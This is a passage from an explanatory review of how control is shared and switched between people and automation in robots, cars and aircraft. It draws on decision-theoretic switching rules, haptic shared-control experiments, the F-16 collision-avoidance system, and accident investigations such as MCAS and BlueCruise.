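| 29 to 87.5 per cent | Ask |
| Above 87.5 per cent | Act |

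These utilities assume that the user is free to answer. A question on the screen does more harm if the user is giving a talk. If that lowers both utilities of asking by 0.3, asking is never the best choice, and the single threshold of 60 per cent applies again. With these figures, asking can be the best choice only if the interruption lowers both utilities by less than 0.22. For the same reason, a car should wait until the driver has finished merging before asking about a distant exit.

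The rule depends on accurate probabilities and utilities. Horvitz lists poor guesses about what users want among the main problems with such programs, along with bad timing and too little thought about drawbacks and benefits. A program that wrongly assigns a 95 per cent probability to its guess will act without asking. The utilities are also hard to set because they should reflect how good or bad each outcome is for the user, which the designer usually has to guess.

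### When nobody answers

Asking a person to decide takes time, and the person may never reply. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe addressed this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). They had built software assistants for their own research group, whose tasks included rescheduling meetings when someone was running late. An early version asked the user what to do and acted by itself if no answer came within a fixed time. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting this way.

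Waiting indefinitely would have been no better, because the other people would have been left sitting in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of timed steps. For example, the assistant asks its user whether to go ahead. If the user has not replied after some minutes, it postpones the meeting by a quarter of an hour to allow more time for an answer. If there is still no reply near the new starting time, the assistant decides by itself. The software chooses the sequence by weighing the likely quality of each party's decision against the harm from delay and the disruption to everyone's plans.

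A simple calculation shows how to set such a deadline. Suppose a driverless car has stopped to ask a remote agent a question. Replies arrive at random, after a minute on average, and the agent's answer is worth 0.3 more than the best thing the car could do alone. Each second of waiting has a one-in-60 chance of gaining 0.3, so it is worth 0.005. But waiting also does harm, because traffic builds up behind the car. If the harm is 0.0001 in the first second, 0.0002 in the second, and so on, then after 50 seconds the harm from waiting another second exceeds the expected gain, and the car should take the best action available to it.

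The deadline should be shorter if agents usually reply within seconds or not at all, because silence then suggests no answer is coming. It should also be shorter where a waiting car does more harm, as at San Francisco's dark junctions.

The machine also needs a safe default for when the operator misses the deadline. In *Mixed-Initiative Control of a Roadable Air Vehicle for Non-Pilots*, Dorneich, Letsu-Dake and colleagues (2015) designed controls for a military vehicle that can both drive and fly. On approach, its sensors scan the landing zone for obstacles, but they cannot tell firm ground from mud, so the operator has to confirm the landing. If the operator does not respond in time, the vehicle breaks off the landing.

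Six people without flight training tried the system in a simulator. When they flew by hand, they made the wrong decision about landing in only 1 per cent of trials, but touched down 11.7 metres from the target on average. The automation alone landed within 1.6 metres but made the wrong decision in 38 per cent of trials. When the automation flew and the person decided, the average miss was 1.4 metres and 3 per cent of decisions were wrong.

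The researchers set up six of every 16 trials so that the automation would be wrong, so the 38 per cent does not measure how good the automation was. Participants caught most of those errors. But each approach lasted only about a minute and they had nothing else to do, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often a busy operator would leave the vehicle to its default.

### Margins and delays

Another of the research group's assistants postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Each postponement followed the rule the assistant had learned, but the rule did not account for how annoying repeated changes are. Rules for switching control can fail in the same way.

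Suppose a robot's software takes over whenever the robot's speed is at least 0.07 metres per second below what it should be, and hands control back as soon as the shortfall drops below that threshold. If the shortfall wavers between 0.069 and 0.071, control switches back and forth several times a second. Neither the person nor the software has control long enough to do anything useful, and the person cannot keep track of who is driving.

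Engineers prevent this with a margin called *hysteresis*. The software might take over at 0.07 but hand back only below 0.03, so small fluctuations no longer cause a switch. A household thermostat likewise turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The designer can also set a minimum time between switches, or average the measurements over several seconds so that one bad reading has little effect.

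All three methods make the system slower to respond, so a designer should let real emergencies bypass them. The margin should be larger when a switch is more demanding for the person. Drivers in a simulator took up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off, so a rule that could change control every five seconds would not give them enough time to recover.

### Testing the idea on robots

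Chiou and colleagues tested mixed-initiative switching between joypad driving and self-navigation on their disaster-site robots. A route planner with a perfect map calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. To detect when things were going badly, the switching software subtracted the robot's actual speed from this figure and averaged the shortfall over time, giving each new reading a weight of 6 per cent.

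When the average shortfall reached 0.07 metres per second, the software switched to the other form of control, unless the robot was reversing, in which case it was probably getting out of a tight spot. The researchers set this threshold by replaying earlier trials, in which only the operator could switch, and finding the value that best matched when operators had done so. With the largest shortfall the software could register, the average takes about 20 readings to reach the threshold.

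In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, false sensor readings disrupted the robot's own navigation. In another, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving.

| First experiment, simulated robot | Time to finish | Workload score | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the operator could switch | 418 s | 44 | 10.4 |
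| Only the software could switch | 392 s | 29 | 3.1 |
| Either could switch | 374 s | 33 | 13.6 |

Mixed initiative looks fastest, but the first row comes from trials that the same people had done seven months earlier, and they may have got better at the course since. The comparison between the other two rows is fairer, because the participants did both in the same experiment and the researchers varied the order. It suggests that letting the operator switch as well works better than leaving switching to the software alone. With mixed initiative, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches. One participant liked knowing that the robot would "do something meaningful" if neglected.

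The second experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After each area, they marked what they had found on a floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disrupted the robot's laser readings, and the wireless signal was weak in one office. This time each person tried every kind of control, in varying order.

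| Second experiment, real robot | Time to finish | Workload score | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joypad only | 366 s | 39 | None |
| Only the operator could switch | 328 s | 26 | 9.1 |
| Either could switch | 350 s | 30 | 15.1 |

Operators were significantly faster when they could switch control themselves than when they had only the joypad. Their speed with mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either. The experiment did not reproduce the gain seen in the simulator, but with 12 people it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

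Chiou and colleagues think the operators and the software kept taking control from each other. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or squeezed slowly past the box. The software detected only that the robot was no longer making progress, so it took over. The operators then took control back to finish what they were doing. The numbers of switches fit this account. On average, the software made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches and the operators made the other 11.7. Operators made 9.1 when the software could not take over.

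The software restarted its average after every switch, which created a delay of a couple of seconds before it could switch again. But reading a sign takes longer than that, so the shortfall built up again while the operator was still busy. A longer delay would have reduced the struggle without removing its cause, which was that the software judged progress towards the next point on the route while the operator was trying to search a room.

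The software made more switches for participants who needed more time. The experiment cannot show whether the switches slowed them down or the software stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

The software could have learned from being overruled. When an operator immediately takes control back, the probability that they want the robot to drive itself, which Horvitz calls p, is much lower. The software should then either ask or leave the operator alone for a while.

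### Calculating the cost of a switch in advance

The robot software reacted to poor performance after it happened. Banik and Hovakimyan's *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) instead compares the expected cost of the rest of the task under each party's control, and includes the cost of switching.

Suppose the machine is in control, and the person would do the rest of the task at a cost that is lower by S. Switching costs the person h, for example in attention, and an agreed handover also costs the machine a. The person's tendency to override is p, the probability that an override actually happens when it is called for. There are three options:

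- Leave the machine in control, which saves nothing and costs nothing.
- Rely on the person to override, which saves p × S on average and costs h.
- Arrange a handover, which saves S and costs h + a.

Relying on an override is better than leaving the machine in control if S is greater than h ÷ p, and better than an agreed handover if S is less than a ÷ (1 − p). Both conditions can be true only if p is at least h ÷ (h + a).

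In the paper's example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If the person is attentive and p is 0.7, relying on an override is best when S is between 0.43 and 0.67. If the person is tired and p is 0.3, relying on an override is never best, and the system should alert them or arrange a handover if the saving is large enough. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating p from how often the person has intervened before.

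The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a set height. Its average penalty was 40.5, against 43.2 with the "human" always in control and 45.6 with the automation always in control. That is 6 and 11 per cent lower, but the paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 per cent. A simple rule that switched control whenever the error passed a limit did worst, at 55.3. The researchers blame unnecessary switches, but the simple rule switched about once per run and their method nearly twice.

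The "human" was a second control program, and the researchers built its tendency to override into the simulation. The descent lasts three seconds, and their method changes control an average of 1.8 times in that period, whereas drivers in experiments took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over once. The model also penalizes the person for every attempted override, even when no override happens, but a real supervisor who fails to step in has often not noticed anything.

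The method grew out of a takeover game. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) models the person and the machine as two players who choose at every moment whether to leave control where it is or seek a change. The machine can take control from the person only if both agree. The person can take control from the machine without agreement, but the attempt succeeds only with a given probability. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. The researchers tested it on a simulated vehicle following a path with one bend, again without human participants.

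The basic game assumes that both players have the same objective. A second version lets their objectives differ, but its simpler solution requires both to have the same estimate of how much better or worse the person's control would be than the machine's. This requirement excludes the struggle in the robot experiment, where the software counted the operator's reading of a sign as failure. The game can help designers plan switches of control between parties who agree about the task, but experiments with people are needed to show how often they agree.

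### A system that takes over at the last moment

The best example of machine-initiated switching in regular use is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter. Pilots fly into the ground when they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrate too long on a target. Warnings did not solve the problem, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014.

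The computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to pull up now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. The system acts only when the predicted path has almost no clearance left. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a collision-avoidance system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore made not harming the aircraft their first priority, not getting in the pilot's way their second, and preventing collisions their third. Test flights showed that pilots found the system a nuisance unless it waited until about a second and a half before recovery became impossible. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then. A pilot who still disagrees can stop the recovery with a paddle switch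 on the control stick.

In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn during training in Arizona. His F-16 dived towards the ground while his instructor radioed him to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft up. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16 and helped develop the system, credited it with saving at least ten pilots. The company has an interest in a high figure, but these saves are easier to verify than most claims about accidents prevented, because the flight data show an aircraft seconds from the ground and a pilot who was not pulling up.

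The conditions also suit machine initiative unusually well. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, so at the last moment p is close to 1. A needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds, whereas failing to pull up when necessary destroys the aircraft and probably kills the pilot. The system does not request confirmation because the pilot would have no time to respond. Unlike the robot software, it does not need to infer the pilot's goal, since almost any goal requires avoiding the ground.

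Emergency braking in cars also acts late by design, but the last safe moment is much harder to calculate on a road because the car ahead may speed up, turn off or stop, whereas hills are fixed and mapped.

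## Can person and machine hold the controls at the same time?

Under a switching rule, one party has full control at any moment, so each handover is abrupt and the party receiving control may not be ready. Shared control lets a designer change how much each party contributes without transferring all control at once.

### Adding the two commands together

In *input blending*, a computer takes a weighted average of the two commands and sends the result to the vehicle. For steering:

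car's steering angle = (1 − a) × driver's angle + a × machine's angle

The weight a ranges from 0 (only the driver steers) to 1 (only the machine steers). Blending works well when driver and machine roughly agree. If the driver steers 8 degrees into a bend and the machine steers 10, equal weights give 9 degrees, and a small error by either has half its effect.

Now suppose a crate lies in the middle of the lane. The driver steers 10 degrees left to pass it, and the machine steers 10 degrees right. Either plan would work. Counting left as positive, equal weights give:

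0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

The car drives straight into the crate. A different fixed weight may not help much. If a is 0.2, the car turns 6 degrees left, which might not be enough to clear the crate.

The driver gets no direct sign of the conflict, because the steering wheel can stand at 10 degrees left while the car goes straight. When the car's path eventually reveals the problem, the driver's natural response is to steer further. To turn the car 10 degrees left against the machine, the driver has to steer 30 degrees left. If the machine then switches to steering 10 degrees left too, the car suddenly turns 20 degrees left, twice as far as the driver intended or the machine commanded.

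### Feeling what the machine is doing

In *haptic* (touch-based) *shared control*, the person and the machine apply force to the same wheel or stick, and its position alone determines what the vehicle does. A motor pulls the wheel towards the machine's target angle and, like a spring, pulls harder the further the driver turns away from that angle.

In the crate example, suppose the motor pulls with 0.2 newton metres for every degree of difference. If the driver holds the wheel at 10 degrees left, the difference is 20 degrees, so the driver has to resist 4 newton metres. On an ordinary steering wheel, that feels like holding up about two kilograms at the rim. The driver knows at once that the machine is steering the other way, and can still go left.

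This arrangement does not abolish averaging. A driver's arms also behave like a spring, and if they are exactly as stiff as the motor's, the wheel settles in the middle and the car hits the crate after all. Leaving out the forces from the tyres, the weight is now:

a = motor's stiffness ÷ (motor's stiffness + driver's stiffness)

The driver can change this weight instantly by gripping harder and tensing the arms. If the arms are four times as stiff as the motor, a falls to 0.2. Relaxing raises a again and lets the machine steer. A computer can also change the weight by making the motor stiffer or softer as the situation changes.

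*A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) turns this advantage into a design rule that each party should directly perceive how the other is changing its intended action, without waiting for the vehicle to move. A force is most informative when it comes from the control that both parties are using. At Nagoya, the first officer could feel from the heavy column that something was opposing him, but not that the autopilot was steadily moving the stabiliser.

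### Loose and tight reins

*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) argues that authority should shift smoothly between person and machine. Engineers find it easiest to design automation that is either on or off, but an alarm that returns full control in a crisis gives the person no time to adjust. Problems with automation can also lead managers to automate more. For example, if pilots make mistakes because they have lost skill, a new rule may give more of their tasks to the automation, and they lose still more skill.

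The researchers want the person to stay in control, interact with the automation continuously, feel what it is doing and where its limits are, and perform better or do less work as a result. They call the strength of the machine's pull its *level of haptic authority*. A designer can set this level anywhere from no pull, where the driver steers manually, to a pull too strong to resist, where the car steers itself.

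The idea resembles riding a horse. On loose reins, the horse finds its own way while the rider feels its movements. To take a particular path, the rider tightens the reins. Goodrich and colleagues built two such settings into a flight simulator. In the "loose-rein" setting, the stick was stiff around the automation's target position. If the pilot kept pushing firmly away from that position, the system switched to "tight reins", which softened the stick and gave the pilot more authority. The automation could later offer to switch back or start the switch itself.

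This version still switches between two fixed levels. Abbink and colleagues built a lane-keeping system that gradually stiffened the wheel as the car got closer to the edge of the lane. Drivers stayed in lane better and made fewer steering movements, although they sometimes resisted the guidance.

The comparison with a horse is imperfect because a horse has its own reasons to avoid a ditch, whereas a steering motor will pull firmly towards an obstacle that the car's sensors have missed. Stiffer guidance therefore helps only when the machine's plan is good.

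### When the guidance pulls the wrong way

In a 2005 simulator study, Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie found that haptic guidance improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29 per cent. But when objects in the lane forced drivers to leave the path the motor was holding, they hit more objects with the guidance than without it.

Drivers sometimes forget to signal a lane change, so a designer can't rely on the signal alone to switch the guidance off. Tsoi and colleagues (2010) let the driver redirect the guidance by pushing on the wheel. Once the driver had pushed hard enough and the next lane was suitable, the motor began to guide the car there. Signaling reduced the push needed. Drivers kept the benefits of lane-keeping and could change lanes with little effort.

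Della Penna and colleagues (2010) found a way to handle a case like the crate. Their system made the steering wheel less stiff around the angle that led into the obstacle. In the most urgent cases, the wheel tended to turn away from that angle to either side, and the driver had to make an effort to keep going straight. The system still had to detect the obstacle, but the driver chose left or right, and the motor then helped to complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often than with no assistance and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

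### Sharing the wheel when either side can miss something

In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) compared haptic shared control with two switching schemes at the University of Michigan. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at a constant 10 metres per second along a road with ten obstacles on its centre line. Each obstacle appeared about four seconds ahead. On every run, two obstacles were invisible to the driver and another two were missing from the machine's data.

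Under "active safety", the driver steered and the machine took over when it predicted a collision. Under "autopilot", the machine steered until the driver pressed a button. In the haptic scheme, both acted on the wheel throughout. The researchers counted how many obstacles the vehicle hit:

| Who could not detect the obstacle | Active safety | Autopilot | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
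| The driver | 19 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| The machine | 0 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 2 of 66 |
| Neither (both could detect it) | 3 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 1 of 198 |
| All obstacles | 22 of 330 | 10 of 330 | 6 of 330 |

Haptic shared control had the fewest hits, but the overall differences between the schemes were not statistically significant. The clearest result on active safety was that drivers often refused to let go of the wheel when the machine steered to avoid an obstacle they could not see, even though the researchers had told them that invisible obstacles existed.

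The haptic scheme also gave slightly tighter paths around the obstacles than either alternative, though its advantage over autopilot averaged only 15 centimetres and barely reached statistical significance.

Sharing control also created errors. When working alone, neither the drivers nor the machine hit any obstacle they could detect, but together they hit nine of the 594 that both could detect. This happened only once with haptic sharing, so the experiment cannot show whether that scheme leads to fewer of these collisions than autopilot.

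With haptic sharing, drivers also reacted later when the machine missed an obstacle. They began to move around it less than 10 metres before reaching it, compared with about 12 metres when both the driver and the machine could detect it. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that drivers were waiting for the machine to act. The machine missed one obstacle in five, far more often than a car on sale should, and drivers who rarely met such a failure might wait longer.

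### Handing over the steering by degrees

Haptic guidance can also make a takeover less abrupt. In *Highly Automated Driving* (Van Dintel, 2019), 30 people played a game on a screen while a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. A stationary vehicle then appeared ahead, and the car asked them to take over, giving them either five or seven seconds. In one drive, they got full control as soon as they intervened. In the other, the car kept guiding the steering to help them change lanes. Each person made ten takeovers in each drive.

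With guidance, drivers got clear of a collision course earlier, followed a steadier path and had lower peak sideways acceleration, but they passed closer to the stationary vehicle. The system always planned a four-second lane change. In the urgent cases, drivers had five seconds and took about two of them to respond, so the planned lane change was still unfinished when they reached the vehicle. Driver and motor also pushed against each other more in these cases, probably because the driver wanted to turn more sharply than the planned path.

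The steadier path is weaker evidence of good driving than it seems, because Van Dintel measured how much each driver's path varied around that driver's own average, and a system that offers the same lane change every time tends to make the paths alike. Four of the five collisions happened without guidance, but in all five the driver had not responded in time. The guidance began only after the driver intervened, so it could not have prevented them. A logging error also gave drivers five seconds instead of seven in 45 of the 150 less urgent takeovers without guidance, and the analysis counted those 45 as urgent.

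Steering assistance may help more when the car starts a handover than when the driver does. *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (Maggi, 2022) studied handovers without time pressure in driving simulators. When the car started the handover, drivers were slow to engage with the steering, and strong assistance was most useful in the first five seconds. Drivers who took over by choice were already engaged, and the assistance sometimes made them steer against it. A car could therefore reduce its assistance gradually after asking the driver to take over, but remove it quickly when the driver takes over unprompted.

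Even with the guidance, drivers in Maggi's experiments could not cope with a lane change until about ten seconds after the handover began, whether the driver or the car started it. A motor can keep the car centred during the handover, but the driver still needs time to find out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

### Who is really in control?

A driver with both hands on the wheel may have little influence over the car, and may still get the blame for a crash. *Meaningful human control* is a standard for judging whether people have enough control over an automated system for it to be fair to hold them responsible. It has two conditions:

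- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the reasons of the people who matter. If a driver wants to leave room for a motorcyclist and the car steers towards the motorcyclist, the car is not tracking the driver's reasons.
- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace responsibility for what the system does to at least one person.

The relevant people may include engineers and regulators as well as the driver. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from the standard to make it easier to apply. The system should operate only in conditions that are morally and technically suitable. People and machine should have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation. People should have the ability and authority to control the outcome. Each of the machine's actions should be linked to someone who knows they are responsible.

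In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested how drivers experience the last three properties. At Delft University of Technology, 24 people in a virtual-reality simulator repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. The car kept to 50 km/h and steered along a recorded path. Once in every automated trial, this path led towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene.

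Each driver did four trials with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In the traded mode, a light turn of the wheel gave the driver full control of the steering, and the machine gradually took it back after the driver had stopped steering for one second. After each trial, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10.

Drivers reacted faster with haptic sharing, and their peak force was lower. The reaction times are hard to compare because the researchers detected a response differently in each mode. With haptic sharing, they looked for the moment when driver and motor pushed against each other, so a driver who was only holding the wheel in place might have counted as reacting. The shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist is a better comparison, since they measured it the same way in both modes. It was longer with haptic sharing,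 by about a third of a standard deviation.

Drivers also rated haptic sharing higher for control, understanding the car and working together with it. George and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory because they had not predicted them and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly. The researchers had told drivers to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, which may be why drivers felt responsible in both modes.

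The more drivers and motor pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. The car took no account of those intentions and followed the same kind of recorded path whatever the drivers did. Drivers who reacted later also tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A driver's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that the driver could prevent a crash. To judge that, an investigator needs to know how much force the driver had to overcome and how much time there was.

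Drivers' comments show that either shared or traded control can make a driver feel less responsible. One driver felt this when the haptic guidance seemed to force a movement, and another when traded control left nothing to do at the wheel. Because the driver and the automation both act on a shared wheel, its angle alone cannot show which of them steered the car into an obstacle.

### The price of constant guidance

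Steering guidance that works well can leave a driver unprepared for its loss. Suppose holding the wheel in a bend takes 3 newton metres, of which the motor supplies 2 and the driver 1. If the motor stops, the driver is applying only a third of the torque needed, and the wheel starts to straighten. A driver with both hands on the wheel will feel this at once, unlike one driving hands-free, but still has to correct it before the car leaves the lane. Fading the guidance out over several seconds would help, if the fault allows that much time.

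Over a longer period, drivers might rely on the guidance or lose some of their skill. Abbink and colleagues expected haptic feedback to preserve skill and help people catch the machine's errors, but acknowledged that nobody had shown this. In 2018, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues still found no solid evidence that shared control reduces the known problems of traded control, because most researchers had compared it only with manual control. The Michigan and Delft experiments did compare it with traded control, but each person drove for less than half an hour.

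Sharing the wheel also gives up much of the convenience of automation, because a driver who has to keep steering cannot read or work. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues accept that traded control may be better when the machine can reliably detect that it will need the person and give enough notice. They expect shared control to be most useful for safety when conditions can change quickly and exceed what the machine's designers planned for. Stationary cars on a motorway at night and a lane marking that disappears in a bend both fit that description.

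All the driving figures above come from simulator experiments, which share the weaknesses of the takeover studies. In the Michigan and Delft experiments, drivers also could not control their speed, even to brake for an obstacle. They knew the machine would fail and met its failures every minute or two, unlike someone who has driven for a year with a wheel that always pulls the right way.

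## How are such failures traced after an accident and found before one?

In a simulator, researchers know what the machine was doing because they programmed it. After a real accident, investigators have to work out what the machine was doing from whatever the vehicle recorded, and then explain the operator's actions. If they stop at "operator error", the next operator will be just as likely to misread the same controls.

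### Where an inquiry stops

On 8 December 2005, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 slid off the end of a snowy runway at Chicago Midway airport and hit a car, killing a child. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the pilots failed to use reverse thrust in time. The review leaves out the finding's second sentence, in which the NTSB wrote that the pilots were using the automatic brakes for the first time and that the unfamiliar system distracted them from the thrust reversers. An airline that read only the first sentence might remind pilots about reverse thrust without letting them practise with new automation before they need it on a short, icy runway.

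A train crash at Southall, west London, in 1997 killed seven people. The driver had passed three signals that meant he should slow down, and had been packing his bag for the end of the journey. The train's warning system, which should have alerted him, was not working. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier judgement that the driver's complacency was the primary cause. That may describe his conduct fairly, but it does not explain why a high-speed train was carrying passengers without a working warning system.

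Investigators have long had questions that take them further. Gawron reproduces five that Barnhart and colleagues proposed in 1975 for every aviation accident or incident:

1. Did the pilot have the necessary information, correct and in a form they could take in quickly enough?
2. Did the pilot evaluate it properly?
3. Did the pilot understand the true state of the aircraft?
4. Did the pilot choose the safest option, and if not, why?
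5. Did the pilot carry out the decision effectively?

"Operator error" usually refers to the fourth or fifth question. On *Manawanui*, the officer correctly chose to turn away from the reef. His difficulty began with the third question, because he did not know that the autopilot was on. Explaining why he did not know means returning to the first question and the design of the bridge.

### What counts as an automation failure?

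Investigators can also stop too early by blaming the automation. On the 737 MAX, MCAS received a false sensor reading and then did what Boeing had programmed it to do. The pilots had to counter the trim even though an engineer might say that the sensor failed and the automation worked.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers use the term "automation failure" either too narrowly or too broadly. A definition limited to broken parts leaves out most of the accidents that interest researchers, while one that includes every unwelcome surprise explains very little. Skraaning and Jamieson propose three kinds of failure caused by automation, and a separate category for mistakes by people and organisations. All but the first of the examples below come from accidents described earlier.

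| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A single part or function stops working | An automatic system loses its power supply |
| Systemic failure | Parts, software or functions work badly together | MCAS repeatedly trims the nose down because of one false reading |
| Interaction breakdown | The design hides or misrepresents what the automation is doing | The autothrottle on Asiana 214 stops controlling speed without the crew noticing |
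| Human or organisational slip or misconception | Someone uses the system wrongly or lacks the training to use it | The first officer at Nagoya accidentally triggers the go-around lever |

The journal published 15 commentaries on the proposal. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, focuses on whether the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing, including when it "performs as designed". On this view, investigators of the Asiana crash need to ask why the crew did not know that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed, but they do not need to decide whether it failed.

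van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule*, sort failures by how they arise. In their scheme, a part can break, the designers can fail to foresee a situation, the person and the automation can coordinate badly, or several automatic functions can interfere with one another. As an example of poor foresight, they describe a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a panel from its fuselage in flight. A device opened the cockpit door automatically when the cabin lost pressure, as its designers intended, but the door swung into a lavatory door and blocked it.

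The scheme also helps explain why MCAS needed human supervision. The faulty sensor indicated a dangerously high angle of attack from the start of each flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person watching that reading would have concluded that the sensor was wrong, because an aircraft close to a stall does not climb like that. MCAS checked only whether its programmed conditions were true. The pilots could not draw this conclusion because their instruments did not show the reading.

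Erin Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, worries about how labels steer investigators after an accident. "Automation failure" leads them to the engineers, and "human performance" leads them to the operator. Neither draws attention to a company or regulator that knew about a problem and left it alone. She suggests labels that can overlap, so that the people responsible for different parts of a problem have to solve it together. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, also wants to widen the inquiry to systems of many people and machines.

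The go-around lever at Nagoya supports Chiou's suggestion. Triggering it was a slip, but the lever's design made that slip easy. An investigator who has to choose one category leaves out either the slip or the design.

A more basic complaint is that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different categories. Pilots may see the same display and make the same mistake whether a frozen probe or a software fault has removed their speed reading. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that they lack this evidence and have begun looking for it in a nuclear power plant simulator. Driving research offers little help so far, because about 88 per cent of the driving experiments that Kanaan and Donmez sorted into these categories involved interaction breakdowns, and only two involved systemic failures.

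For now, the categories are most useful to researchers planning experiments, as Skraaning and Jamieson intended. They help researchers consider ways automation can fail besides suddenly switching off, but investigators cannot use them to determine which remedy will work.

### What the records leave out

An investigator cannot classify a failure without knowing what the machine was doing. Nearly all new cars in the United States have an event data recorder, but the federal rule on what it must store about a crash does not require any data on partial automation. The recorder may therefore show the car's speed but not whether the car was steering itself.

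The NTSB met this problem in its investigation of the two BlueCruise crashes. In San Antonio, the car's main BlueCruise computer saved no data on the crash. A separate system sent data to Ford during the trip, but its record stopped 5 minutes and 30 seconds before impact. In Philadelphia, the computer saved only the last two seconds before the crash. The NTSB needed Ford's help to read some of the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to do it. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

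The national statistics have a similar gap. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report a serious crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it. "Serious" includes any crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a truck towed the car away, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB called.

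Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total. The next highest total for a carmaker was 99, and nine companies reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83 per cent of its reports came from that data. The NTSB's figures imply that automatically sent data accounted for only about a quarter of the reports from all other carmakers together. By 2023, more than half of the new cars from the other major manufacturers had lane centring, so the NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain such a large gap. It concludes that these crashes are probably underreported.

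Differences in how companies learn of crashes can distort comparisons between them. Suppose two companies' systems each have 200 serious crashes in 100 million miles, or two per million. One company's cars report crashes automatically, and it learns of 180. The other relies on complaints and news stories, and learns of 20. The first company seems nine times as dangerous. The second could in good faith publish a rate of 0.2 crashes per million miles, a tenth of the true figure.

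Tesla's 2,439 reports therefore do not show that its system is more dangerous than others, or that companies with few reports have safe systems. A crash rate also depends on the number of miles driven with the system on, which companies do not have to report. The reports do not show what caused a crash either. If a driver switched the system off 20 seconds before a crash and then ran a red light, the crash would still appear in the database.

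Aviation's voluntary reports have a different weakness. In a 1996 review that Gawron describes, an FAA team found lack of mode awareness in only 6 per cent of reports, and suggested that people cannot easily report something they were unaware of.

In letters from April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to record whether the system was available and engaged, whether it had refused to activate, what alerts it gave, and any faults. It also asked that such cars notify their manufacturer automatically after a serious crash. These requests replace ones from 2017, including one for the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB closed the 2017 requests as "unacceptable action".

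### Who answers for a shared action?

An investigator tries to find out what should change, while a court decides who should be punished or pay. US law keeps these inquiries separate by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

When people and machines share control, the person closest to an accident often had only limited control but takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

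The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is often cited as an example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The employee in the driver's seat was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Elish's description only partly fits this case, because the operator could have prevented the collision by watching the road, as her job required. But she was the only one prosecuted, even though Uber had weakened the safeguards around her and had more control over the tests' safety.

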